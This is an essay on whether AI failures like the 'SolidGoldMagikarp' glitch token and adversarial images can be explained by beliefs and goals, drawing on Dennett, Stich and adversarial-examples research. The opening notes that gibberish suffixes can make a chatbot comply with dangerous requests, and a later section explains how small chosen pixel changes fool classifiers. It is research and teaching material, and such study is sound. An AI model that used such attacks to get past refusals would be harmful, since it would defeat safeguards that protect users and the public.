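# Adversarial suffixes, glitch tokens and the limits of explaining AI models by beliefs and goals

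## Three ways of explaining a system, and how language models read text

Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, sometimes fail in ways that a person never would. A program that labels photographs can give a picture an absurd label after a change too small to see. A chatbot that normally refuses dangerous requests may comply with one if someone adds a string of gibberish to the end. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the gibberish an adversarial suffix. These failures matter for security. They also matter to the philosophy of mind, because people routinely explain what AI systems do by saying what the systems believe and want, and the failures fit that kind of explanation badly.

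In a well-known case from early 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered "distribute" when a user asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front, though it could repeat almost any other string. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, got the same answer reliably over many attempts. OpenAI had apparently patched the chatbot by 14 February. A person asked to repeat a strange word might mishear it, ask for it again or decline to say it, but it is hard to name a belief or wish that would lead anyone from this string to "distribute".

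### Predicting a chess computer

The usual terms for sorting such cases come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would trace the energy of her keystrokes through every component until the machine printed its reply. This method assumes nothing beyond physics, and it also covers breakdowns, since she can use it to predict that a flooded or unplugged computer will make no move. Dennett thought the method would work in principle but that nobody could carry it out, because a computer has far too many physical variables.

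The design stance avoids most of that work. A player who has the chess computer's program can follow its instructions to work out the reply, whatever the machine is made of, but she has to assume that the machine works as its designers intended. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips, but predicting the behaviour of a clock full of liquid helium requires physics. One can also describe the same design at several levels. The chess computer can be treated as a set of parts that propose strategies and test their consequences, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At each level, one predicts what the computer will do by assuming that every part will work as designed.

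By 1971 the best chess programs had already grown too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was to work out the most rational move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information available to the machine, and to expect that move. This is the intentional stance. ("Intentional" is a technical term for beliefs, desires and other states that are about something, and has little to do with acting on purpose.) *True Believers* sets out the procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. The player no longer needs the circuit diagram or the program. She still assumes that the machine works as designed, but now she also assumes that the design is good enough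 to find the best move.

Predicting behavior from beliefs and goals can save an enormous amount of work. Dennett offered to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians how much seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He needed no neuroscience, only the assumption that mathematicians can do such arithmetic and want to get it right. He also recognized that because the prediction doesn't rest on any particular account of how a mathematician's brain works, its success doesn't confirm one.

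A prediction from the intentional stance can fail for reasons that nobody could foresee from that stance, because the fault lies in the design, which the stance takes for granted. When a prediction about a person fails, the predictor first revises the beliefs (he did not hear the question, he does not know English) or goals attributed to that person, and only later doubts the person's rationality. If the revisions pile up, predictions become cumbersome and uncertain, and the predictor eventually drops the assumption of rationality and works from the design stance instead. Dennett thought a theory of the mind should make this move wherever possible, because an explanation that stops at beliefs and desires leaves somebody's intelligence unexplained.

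### What it takes to have a belief

In 1971 Dennett dismissed the question of whether a system that people can predict in this way really has beliefs. He observed that the calculation comes out the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or of its "information-store". Ten years later he made a stronger claim, that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

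That is a version of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three tests for whether an attribution explains well. It should yield sufficiently accurate predictions. It should have power, meaning that it yields predictions across many circumstances that can be specified independently. It should also be tractable, meaning that the predictions are easy to derive. The hypothesis that a falling apple wants to reach the ground is tractable enough, but it has no power because nobody can say independently when the apple has this desire. Gravity explains the fall far better. By contrast, beliefs and desires explain a friend buying coffee better than atomic physics does. Physics would be more accurate in principle, but it is useless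 for predicting whether she will want a second cup.

The tests also allow for people being wrong about whether a system has beliefs. Somebody who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, might be convinced that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald reply that describing ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its blunders, so the attribution is wrong by the interpretationist's own standard, however convincing the conversation was.

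The main rival view, representationalism, holds that beliefs are representations stored in the head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view. Someone who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, for example, stores a representation with that content. The representation counts as a belief because she can use it to draw inferences, make plans and tell her daughter about snails a few days later. Dennett compared asking whether a person has a certain belief, on this view, to asking whether she has a certain virus. Both are questions about an internal fact, though an outside observer can make an educated guess.

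A thought experiment from the same encyclopedia entry shows how the two views differ. An alien named Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behaviour is perfectly normal by human standards, but nobody knows what goes on inside him. An interpretationist can say at once that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist must first learn, or at least bet, that something inside him stores that content, because, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes, representationalists are committed to a particular cognitive architecture. Dennett's position borrows from both camps. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that one can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy and seeing how well it works.

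Philosophers now ask both sorts of question about language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) looks first for internal representations, drawing on research into the models' inner workings, and then for stable dispositions to act. For an interpretationist, an anomaly like "distribute" is a failed prediction, so it counts directly against attributing beliefs to the model, though it is one failure among a great many successes. Lederman and Mahowald point out that beliefs and desires don't explain why people shiver or make slips of the tongue either, and nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. For a representationalist, the odd answer matters only as evidence about the internal states that produced it.

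### From text to tokens and back

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts text into numbers. It does this by cutting the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, which the model processes as single items. The full list of possible tokens is the vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, gives 128,000 for a newer family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

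A program chooses most of these entries. In byte-pair encoding, the method OpenAI used, the program starts from single bytes, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as one token, usually with the preceding space included, while rare words stay in several pieces. " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the space, was a single token, number 43,453. Developers fix the vocabulary before training the model, which then receives only the number of each token, not its spelling.

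Each token number corresponds to one row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the token. In the smallest version of GPT-2 the list has 768 numbers, so each embedding is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Rumbelow and Watkins found that tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together in this space. The rows start as random numbers, and training moves the points into this arrangement.

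The embedding table belongs to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that settle which output follows from which input. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts them by a procedure that is simple to state. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every vocabulary entry as the next token. If the token that actually came next had received probability p, the loss, a measure of error, is L = −log p. It is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The training program moves every weight a small step against its slope,

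w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to more text. Developers call this stage pretraining, and a large model goes through hundreds of billions of tokens of it. The task throughout is next-token prediction.

Suppose that somebody gives a pretrained model the words "Seven times five is". The tokenizer typically cuts them into four tokens: "Seven", " times", " five" and " is". Four numbers go in, and the model looks up four embeddings and adds information about their order. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation named attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions, so that the list standing at " is" comes to carry information about the seven, the five and the multiplication. From that last list the model computes a score z for every entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities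 by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

so that higher scores get larger shares and the shares add up to 1. If the model has picked up the multiplication table, " thirty" gets most of the probability. The surrounding software either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or simply takes the likeliest one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again. The next two rounds yield "-" and "five".

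The intentional stance gives the same answer in one step, as it did for Dennett's mathematicians. It would also lead us to predict that a model able to repeat words will repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". ChatGPT replied "distribute" instead, which means that it ranked a token that starts that word above every token that could have started the correct answer. This describes the error in terms of the computation but doesn't yet explain it.

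A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. It continues text, and a plausible continuation of one exam question is another exam question. Developers therefore collect example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and train the model on them with the same gradient method. Then people compare alternative answers from the model, and another round of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the preferred kind more likely. Some of the examples and comparisons involve dangerous requests, with a refusal as the preferred answer. After such a request, the trained model gives much higher probability to tokens that begin a refusal than to tokens that begin a compliant reply. A company may add separate filters to its product, but the model's own refusals come from the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic.

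This complicates the design stance a little. The programmers of Dennett's chess program could say, at least in principle, what each part was for, but nobody wrote the weights of a language model. Developers chose the layout of the network, the text and the goal of training, and training set the weights. A design-stance prediction about a model therefore has to draw on how it was trained to work, much as Dennett let natural selection stand in for a designer when he imagined predicting the creatures of a distant planet. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also follow the arithmetic through the network unit by unit. An online essay, *Making the “stance” explicit*, gives explanation by which neurons fired as an example of the physical stance. This seems closer to a low-level design stance, since it follows the computation and ignores the chips, while a physical prediction would start from voltages.

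Every day, people predict what chatbots will do by treating them as assistants that know things and try to help, and they are mostly right. Are answers like "distribute" evidence against describing a model in terms of beliefs and goals, or do they only show where that description stops working? Where it stops working, have explanations based on the training data or the model's inner workings predicted anything that nobody already knew?

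## When behaviour cannot be explained by beliefs and goals

A man standing under a tree in a downpour probably wants to stay dry. But as Dennett pointed out in 1971, we can't infer from where he stands that he believes it is raining unless we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can't infer that he wants to stay dry unless we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. An interpreter could instead say that the man wants to get wet and thinks rain falls only under trees. She can find a belief and a wish to match anything somebody does, as long as she adjusts one to suit the other.

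The psychologist B. F. Skinner distrusted such explanations because, in Dennett's telling, he suspected that they fit the data too easily, as when a doctor in Molière explains the effect of a sleeping powder by its sleep-inducing power. But we can test the two explanations of the man under the tree by what he does next. If he wants to stay dry, he will probably accept an umbrella and leave when the rain stops. If he wants to get wet, he should walk out as soon as he notices the rain falling elsewhere.

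Some story about beliefs and goals fits any behaviour, so a definition of inexplicable behaviour should also consider prediction. Behaviour is unintelligible at the intentional level when no attribution of beliefs and goals both makes sense of it and helps to predict it. An attribution makes sense of an act if the act would be reasonable, or at least an understandable mistake, for someone with those beliefs and goals. It helps to predict if a person who accepted it beforehand would foresee this act, or others connected with it, better than a person who didn't.

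Any conclusion that beliefs and goals cannot explain a behaviour is provisional, because nobody can try every possible combination of them. It also applies only to that behaviour, since a person can act inexplicably for one second and make perfect sense for the rest of the day.

### Oddities that beliefs and goals do explain

Much behaviour that looks strange at first is intelligible by this definition. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) imagines an engineer named Oscar who has to halt any factory operation that might cause an explosion. Oscar lets one go ahead, and there is an explosion. The data in front of him logically entailed an equation that every competent safety engineer recognizes as a sign of trouble, but nobody could have known that the data entailed it until a Cambridge professor proved the necessary theorem six months later. Oscar did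 what we would expect of a conscientious engineer who lacked that knowledge.

When someone has a false belief, predictions from the intentional stance can be more accurate than predictions from the facts. Dennett imagines a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two drawings. The man then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another. To predict which button he will press, we need to know which line he believes is longer, and we can't learn that by measuring the lines.

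Stich also describes a man, Smith, who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but buys a chocolate bar and eats it anyway. This is ordinary irrationality, and anyone who knows about Smith's craving can predict that he would probably eat more chocolate if it were within reach. Another of Stich's characters, Brown, collects spiders. He dislikes hot weather, but spends his vacation in the Nevada desert looking for a spider that has no economic value and that he doesn't find pretty. His goal is unfamiliar to most of us, but once we know about it, the trip makes sense and we can guess what else he might want.

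A random choice can be intelligible too. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives the example of a language model that continues the phrase "long explanations of AI are" with "dull" at a probability of 0.4, and with "fascinating" or "irrelevant" at 0.3 each. If the word is drawn at random from these probabilities, nobody can predict which one will appear, but any of the three would finish the sentence sensibly. Randomness therefore can't be all that makes ChatGPT's "distribute" hard to explain, because ChatGPT gave that reply reliably and it was never a sensible one.

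### Stich and Dennett on irrational people

Smith's chocolate is a problem for Dennett, whose procedure tells the predictor to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, because Smith ought not to want the chocolate. Stich thought this objection was devastating, since we explain irrational people by their beliefs and desires all the time. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks quarters are worth 23 cents. Likewise, an astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. Our ideas of excuse, blame and absent-mindedness depend on explanations like these, and Stich argued that we would have to give them all up if only ideally rational systems had beliefs.

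Psychologists would lose a field of research as well. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told subjects about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Most subjects thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, since P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two statements A and B. Kahneman and his colleagues explained the error by suggesting that people judge an outcome to be more probable when it resembles their picture of a typical case. Psychologists can use this rule of thumb to predict people's other mistakes while still describing them as having beliefs.

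In his early paper, Dennett argued that anyone who wants to predict the lapses of real believers has to stop talking about belief. When a person avows contradictory beliefs, he wrote, "there is no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse". He compared the case to a population of poor chess players who make, on average, three illegal moves per game without noticing. We wouldn't say that they play a different game whose rules allow three illegal moves. To predict what they actually do, we stop talking about chess moves and talk about their habits of pushing pieces of wood around a board.

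He expected such lapses to be fairly rare, because natural selection should favour creatures with true beliefs. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs. An animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poison will have many false beliefs, but they may help it live longer.

In Stich's view, we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining." We can therefore make sense of the kinds of irrationality we know from our own lives. Otto, a junior employee at Oscar's factory, is harder to understand. He has memorized the instruction to order an evacuation when the red light flashes, but when it flashes, he does nothing. If he claims that he remembered the plan and saw the light, but that evacuating never occurred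 to him, nobody will accept the excuse. We look for a hidden motive because we can't imagine making that mistake.

Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, answered by returning to the lemonade stand. When a customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, apologize and hand over the missing two cents, because we credit him with normal beliefs about money and a normal wish to be honest. Those attributions don't explain the slip itself, however, and there may be no good answer to exactly what he believed about the sum while he was counting out the coins. Dennett readily accepted this. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his view from the same year that in such degenerate cases there is "no fact of the matter" about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has.

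I­t seems to me that is too quick to treat this as a draw.

Stich is right that "he is not very good at sums" predicts more mistakes, especially with harder sums, though it doesn't predict which wrong amount the boy will hand over, as Dennett points out. Dennett also admitted, in a footnote that Stich quotes, that chess players predict lapses ("He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen"). He thought that such rules of thumb would become predictions from the design stance if anyone gave them rigorous support. Much of the dispute is therefore about where the design stance begins. Both accept that attribution falters in a case like Otto's. The definition can still count the boy's error as intelligible, since a familiar human limitation makes sense of it and helps to predict others.

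If we use Stich's yardstick and measure other systems against ourselves, we may find a nonhuman system unintelligible merely because it is unlike us. Requiring that beliefs and goals predict behaviour gives some protection, because even a very alien goal would pass if it let us predict what the system would do.

Smithies and colleagues go further than Stich and argue that the concept of belief sets no minimum standard of rationality. They think we can conceive of whole communities of mad believers, and that we understand belief partly from the inside, as a feeling of conviction. If they are right, a creature could have beliefs that no interpreter could ever use to predict its behaviour. Calling behaviour unintelligible is then a claim about how we can explain it, and only an interpretationist would treat it as direct evidence about whether the beliefs exist.

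### Slips of the tongue and delusions

Dennett's bet on the mathematicians allowed for a few slips of the tongue. Suppose one of them, asked for seven times five, says "forty-five". She knows the answer and wants to give it, so her beliefs and goals point to a different word from the one she said. A Freudian might suggest a hidden wish, but unless that wish also helps predict her other slips or actions, it is an invention to fit the case. At the intentional level, we can't explain the slip, but we can explain why she corrects it when she hears it. We call it a slip only because we are confident that she believes the answer is thirty-five.

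Delusions caused by brain damage or illness are harder to classify. People with the Capgras delusion say an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and people with the Cotard delusion say they are dead. The philosopher Maura Tumulty calls these the clearest examples of states that we are strongly tempted to call beliefs but that don't look like beliefs on many standard accounts. A man who says his wife is an impostor may never look for his real wife, but he will probably repeat the claim tomorrow and may treat the woman in his house with suspicion. Lisa Bortolotti's *Precis of Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2012) defends the view that clinical delusions are beliefs.

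A good part of the man's behaviour is intelligible by the definition, because the attribution helps us predict it. His failure to search for his wife is much less intelligible, and his other beliefs and goals don't explain how he came to hold his false belief. *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) distinguishes false beliefs that arise when the belief-forming system breaks down, such as delusions, from those that arise when it works normally, such as those based on incomplete information. To explain a false belief caused by a breakdown, we need to know what went wrong in the system.

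### A model that seems to avoid a word

Rumbelow and Watkins asked OpenAI's models to repeat certain strings and got evasions and insults as well as "distribute". Someone who reads that a model claimed not to hear the user, or called the user a name, may well conclude that it is avoiding a forbidden word. On this reading, the model recognizes the word, believes it must not say it, and wants to get out of the request. The evasion would be a polite way out, the insult a rude one, and "distribute" a decoy. This explanation fits everything in the transcript, and people do sometimes behave this way.

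Suppose an observer adopts the forbidden-word reading before the model answers, and has to predict the first token of the reply. The reading rules out the few tokens that could begin the forbidden word, but it doesn't rank the others. If she assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, her loss, by the measure developers use in training, is ln 50,257, or about 10.8. If she first excludes ten tokens, her loss is ln 50,247, which is still about 10.8. She could do far better by favouring the words with which chatbots usually begin their replies, but she wouldn't need the forbidden-word reading to do that.

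She might make the reading more specific and say that the model treats the word like a dangerous request. She could then predict that its reply will begin with an apology or a refusal. Some evasions might fit this prediction, but the insult and "distribute" would not. To keep the reading, she would have to add that the model was annoyed on one occasion and sly on another, and her only evidence for these moods would be the replies they were supposed to explain.

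The same reading would work well for a chatbot whose operator had secretly told it never to say "lemon". An observer who guessed the rule could predict that the chatbot would write "a sour yellow fruit" instead, and would avoid the word in recipes as well as when asked to repeat it, with or without a capital letter or a space in front. She could also predict that it would say "lemon" once the operator lifted the ban. Anyone who thinks " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a forbidden word can try the same checks. She should also be able to say, without first testing the model, which other words it will avoid and why. Otherwise her explanation lacks what Lederman and Mahowald call power.

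A simpler attribution, that the model wants to say "distribute" whenever it sees " SolidGoldMagikarp", only restates the observed regularity as a desire. It predicts the next trial very well because the answer was so reliable. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that excludes such cases: talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett wanted to avoid counting thermostats as thinkers. The supposed desire to say "distribute" fails his condition because it covers one kind of episode and connects it with nothing else the model does.

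Attributing a goal that covers everything, such as wanting to predict text with as little error as possible, does not help either. *Making the “stance” explicit* notes that attributing this want to a model that has only been pretrained adds nothing to the design stance. It would apply equally to "thirty-five" and "distribute", so it gives no reason to expect one over the other. These replies are unintelligible at the intentional level unless someone finds a better attribution, which would have to let an observer predict in advance which strings the model would fail to repeat.

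## Adversarial images and the rival explanations of them

An image classifier is easier to study than a chatbot. It receives a picture as a list of numbers, usually three for the colour of each pixel, and computes a probability for every label on a fixed list. It doesn't converse, so nobody is tempted to blame a wrong label on slyness or annoyance. But researchers disagree about whether some of its odd labels are mistakes.

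### Altered photographs and nonsense patterns

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small to see could make a network give a photograph almost any label, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such pictures. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), a network correctly labelled a photograph "panda" but labelled an altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

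Researchers usually limit the size of the change. If x is the list of numbers for a picture and δ is the list of changes to them, then x + δ is an adversarial image when the network's most likely label for it is wrong and δ changes no number by more than a small amount ε. For small photographs, ε is usually 8/255, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

Other pictures get confident labels without resembling anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated patterns by a process modelled on evolution, keeping those that a network labelled most confidently. The network had learned a thousand categories from 1.3 million photographs. Some patterns looked like television static and others like abstract designs, and the network labelled some of each with over 99% confidence. A few labels make a little sense in hindsight. The "baseball"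 had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the network was responding to typical parts of an object more than to how they fit together.

Unlike the altered panda, which the network labelled correctly before the change, static has no correct label on the list. The network's probabilities must add up to 1, but it could spread them evenly, at 0.1% for each of a thousand labels, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a good classifier would do roughly that. A network that is 99% confident that static is a motorcycle is therefore wrong to be so confident. This overconfidence also occurs without specially bred patterns. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave some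 digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the pictures.

### How tiny changes add up

Early explanations of adversarial images blamed the complicated, nonlinear shape of the functions that deep networks compute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. Suppose a classifier tells two kinds of picture apart by multiplying each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results:

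s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

A positive score gives one label and a negative score gives the other. If somebody changes each pixel by ηᵢ, the score changes by Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ. With no pixel allowed to change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own weight, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Then no two contributions cancel, and the score rises by

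ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = εmn,

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight.

If each pixel in a 1,000-pixel picture has a weight of size 0.01 and changes by 0.05, it contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the chosen change moves the score by 0.5. If the changes go up or down at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of the sum is 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016. A picture with a score of −0.3 would get the other label after the chosen change, but almost never after random changes of the same size. With 100,000 pixels and the same weights, the chosen change moves the score by 50 and a random one by about 0.16, though each pixel changes no more than before. This is why the grain in an ordinary photograph rarely fools a network, while a carefully chosen change of the same size easily does.

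Developers build deep networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole aren't linear. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture by increasing amounts in one adversarial direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly. They also found that training on pictures with random noise hardly helped, since the network still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the adversarial images in their test. Training on adversarial images cut a similar network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

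Linearity also helps explain why a picture made to fool one network often fools another. Two networks that learn the same task may end up with similar weights, so the same change pushes both in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered picture wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a much less linear classifier did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

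A network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a common type of image network usually has adversarial examples when its weights are still random, under some conditions on its depth and layout. The linear case shows why. If a picture has d numbers and overall length ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares), random weights of typical size 1 give it a score of about ‖x‖. The list of weights has a length of about √d, so a step of length ‖x‖/√d directly against the weights is enough to bring the score to zero. For a small photograph with 3,072 numbers, that step is roughly a fifty-fifth of the picture's length. They proved that a step of this order also works for the deeper networks.

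If this is all that happens, "gibbon" is a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a classifier has no good reason to respond differently to two pictures that differ by less than a camera can record. Their explanation comes from the design stance and mentions no belief about pandas or gibbons. But it doesn't explain why a trained network's weights point in the directions they do, and those directions come from the training data.

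### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that many of these directions correspond to real regularities in photographs. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive under the worst permitted change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

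In the example with 1,000 pixels, suppose the score averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs. The score helps predict the label, but a deliberately chosen change that lowers it by 0.5 brings the average for cats down to −0.2. If the averages were 2 and −2, the same change would leave the average for cats at 1.5, which is still positive. Training favors any feature that lowers the network's error, so it doesn't favor ears or tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

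In one of two tests of the idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from a set of training pictures. They took a network that already resisted small changes and rebuilt each picture so that this network's last layer responded as before, while other features no longer indicated the label. A new network trained on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way classified normal photographs well and resisted attack. When they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on the results still classified normal photographs well but had almost no resistance to attack.

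The other experiment kept the faint patterns but made everything visible misleading. Each training picture was altered slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, and the picture was then relabelled to match, so nearly every picture would look mislabelled to a person. The researchers then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with their normal labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

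| What the new network trained on | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs with normal labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. In the version with fixed labels, every cat might be relabelled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that learned only from visible shapes would therefore call normal cats deer and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint changes.

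These results also suggest why adversarial images transfer between networks. If different networks learn the same faint patterns, a change that disturbs those patterns should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by images made to fool the original network.

### Did the first network leak its knowledge?

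The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the new network was learning from the old one. The strange labels came from the old network, which had been trained on correct labels, so they carried information about what it had learned.

To show that faint changes weren't needed, Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to relabel the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, without altering the pictures. A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures labelled 49.7% of normal test pictures correctly. In another test, he had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognized 91% of handwritten digits.

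Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network must be learning the features the old one used, rather than just copying its weights. This, they wrote, "is actually precisely our hypothesis". They suggested that Wallace's results have the same explanation. If a half-trained network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on this error would learn the same association, which is often correct.

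Wallace showed that learning from wrong labels is less mysterious than it sounds and can happen without adversarial changes. But the new network may have learned from things that people can see in his unaltered pictures, such as a green field. In the fixed-label experiment, what people can see points to the wrong answer. The information did come from the first network, as Wallace argued, but it reached the second through patterns that are faint to us and also occur in normal photographs.

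Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked how much a classifier could learn from robust features alone. With random new labels, the classifier reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, so the faint changes had evidently strengthened some robust features too. With fixed new labels it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. The original experiment's lower score, 43.7% with fixed labels, is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than its higher one.

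Some adversarial images have nothing useful in them. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures so that they fooled one network 98.6% of the time but hardly ever fooled another. When he repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, the new network got only 2.5% of normal photographs right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes with the wrong names. When he repeated it with the usual kind of altered picture, the network got 23.7% or 33.2% right, depending on how he measured the size of the change. Both results were weaker than the original. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs.

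In Nakkiran's pictures, the wrong label is a quirk of one network and plainly a mistake. Where a non-robust feature is responsible, the network relies on evidence that is usually good but that somebody has planted to mislead it. "Gibbon" is still the wrong answer if the question is which animal the photograph shows, but the faint pattern that normally goes with gibbons is in the picture. This makes the error a little more like that of Dennett's man who presses the wrong button because of an illusion. We can predict what the man will do because we can see which line looks longer, but we can't see the faint patterns. We have to learn about them by measuring networks, and we are then predicting from the design stance.

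### Patterns made by the instrument

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks both sides of this debate overlooked a possibility. He argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that a pattern may be an artefact, produced systematically by the interaction of an instrument with the world, rather than random noise or a real feature of the thing in the picture.

The Doppler effect is a familiar example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn is making the same sound throughout. Someone who doesn't know about the effect will wrongly conclude that the horn's sound changed, while weather forecasters use the same effect to work out how fast a storm is approaching.

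Another example, the Gibbs phenomenon, appears when engineers approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum of the waves overshoots beside the jump and reaches about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the signal jumps but exaggerates how high it goes. Buckner also recalls a forest on his cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him visual migraines. He had them nowhere else in the country, so they were a reliable sign of where he was, although nobody would call them a feature of the forest.

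We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a faint pattern is like this. Buckner connects this difficulty to a puzzle about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds after that date. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because we are used to it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave our ancestors a sense of similarity that helped them survive, so we have some reason to trust it.

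A neural network doesn't share that history, and it may sort the world by features we would never have picked. Buckner warns against dismissing them for that reason. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. To tell whether such a feature is real, he suggests checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether acting on it changes anything else. Adversarial images seem to pass the first check because they transfer between networks. But the networks in these experiments were trained in much the same way, so they might share an artefact, just as many different cameras produce lens flare.

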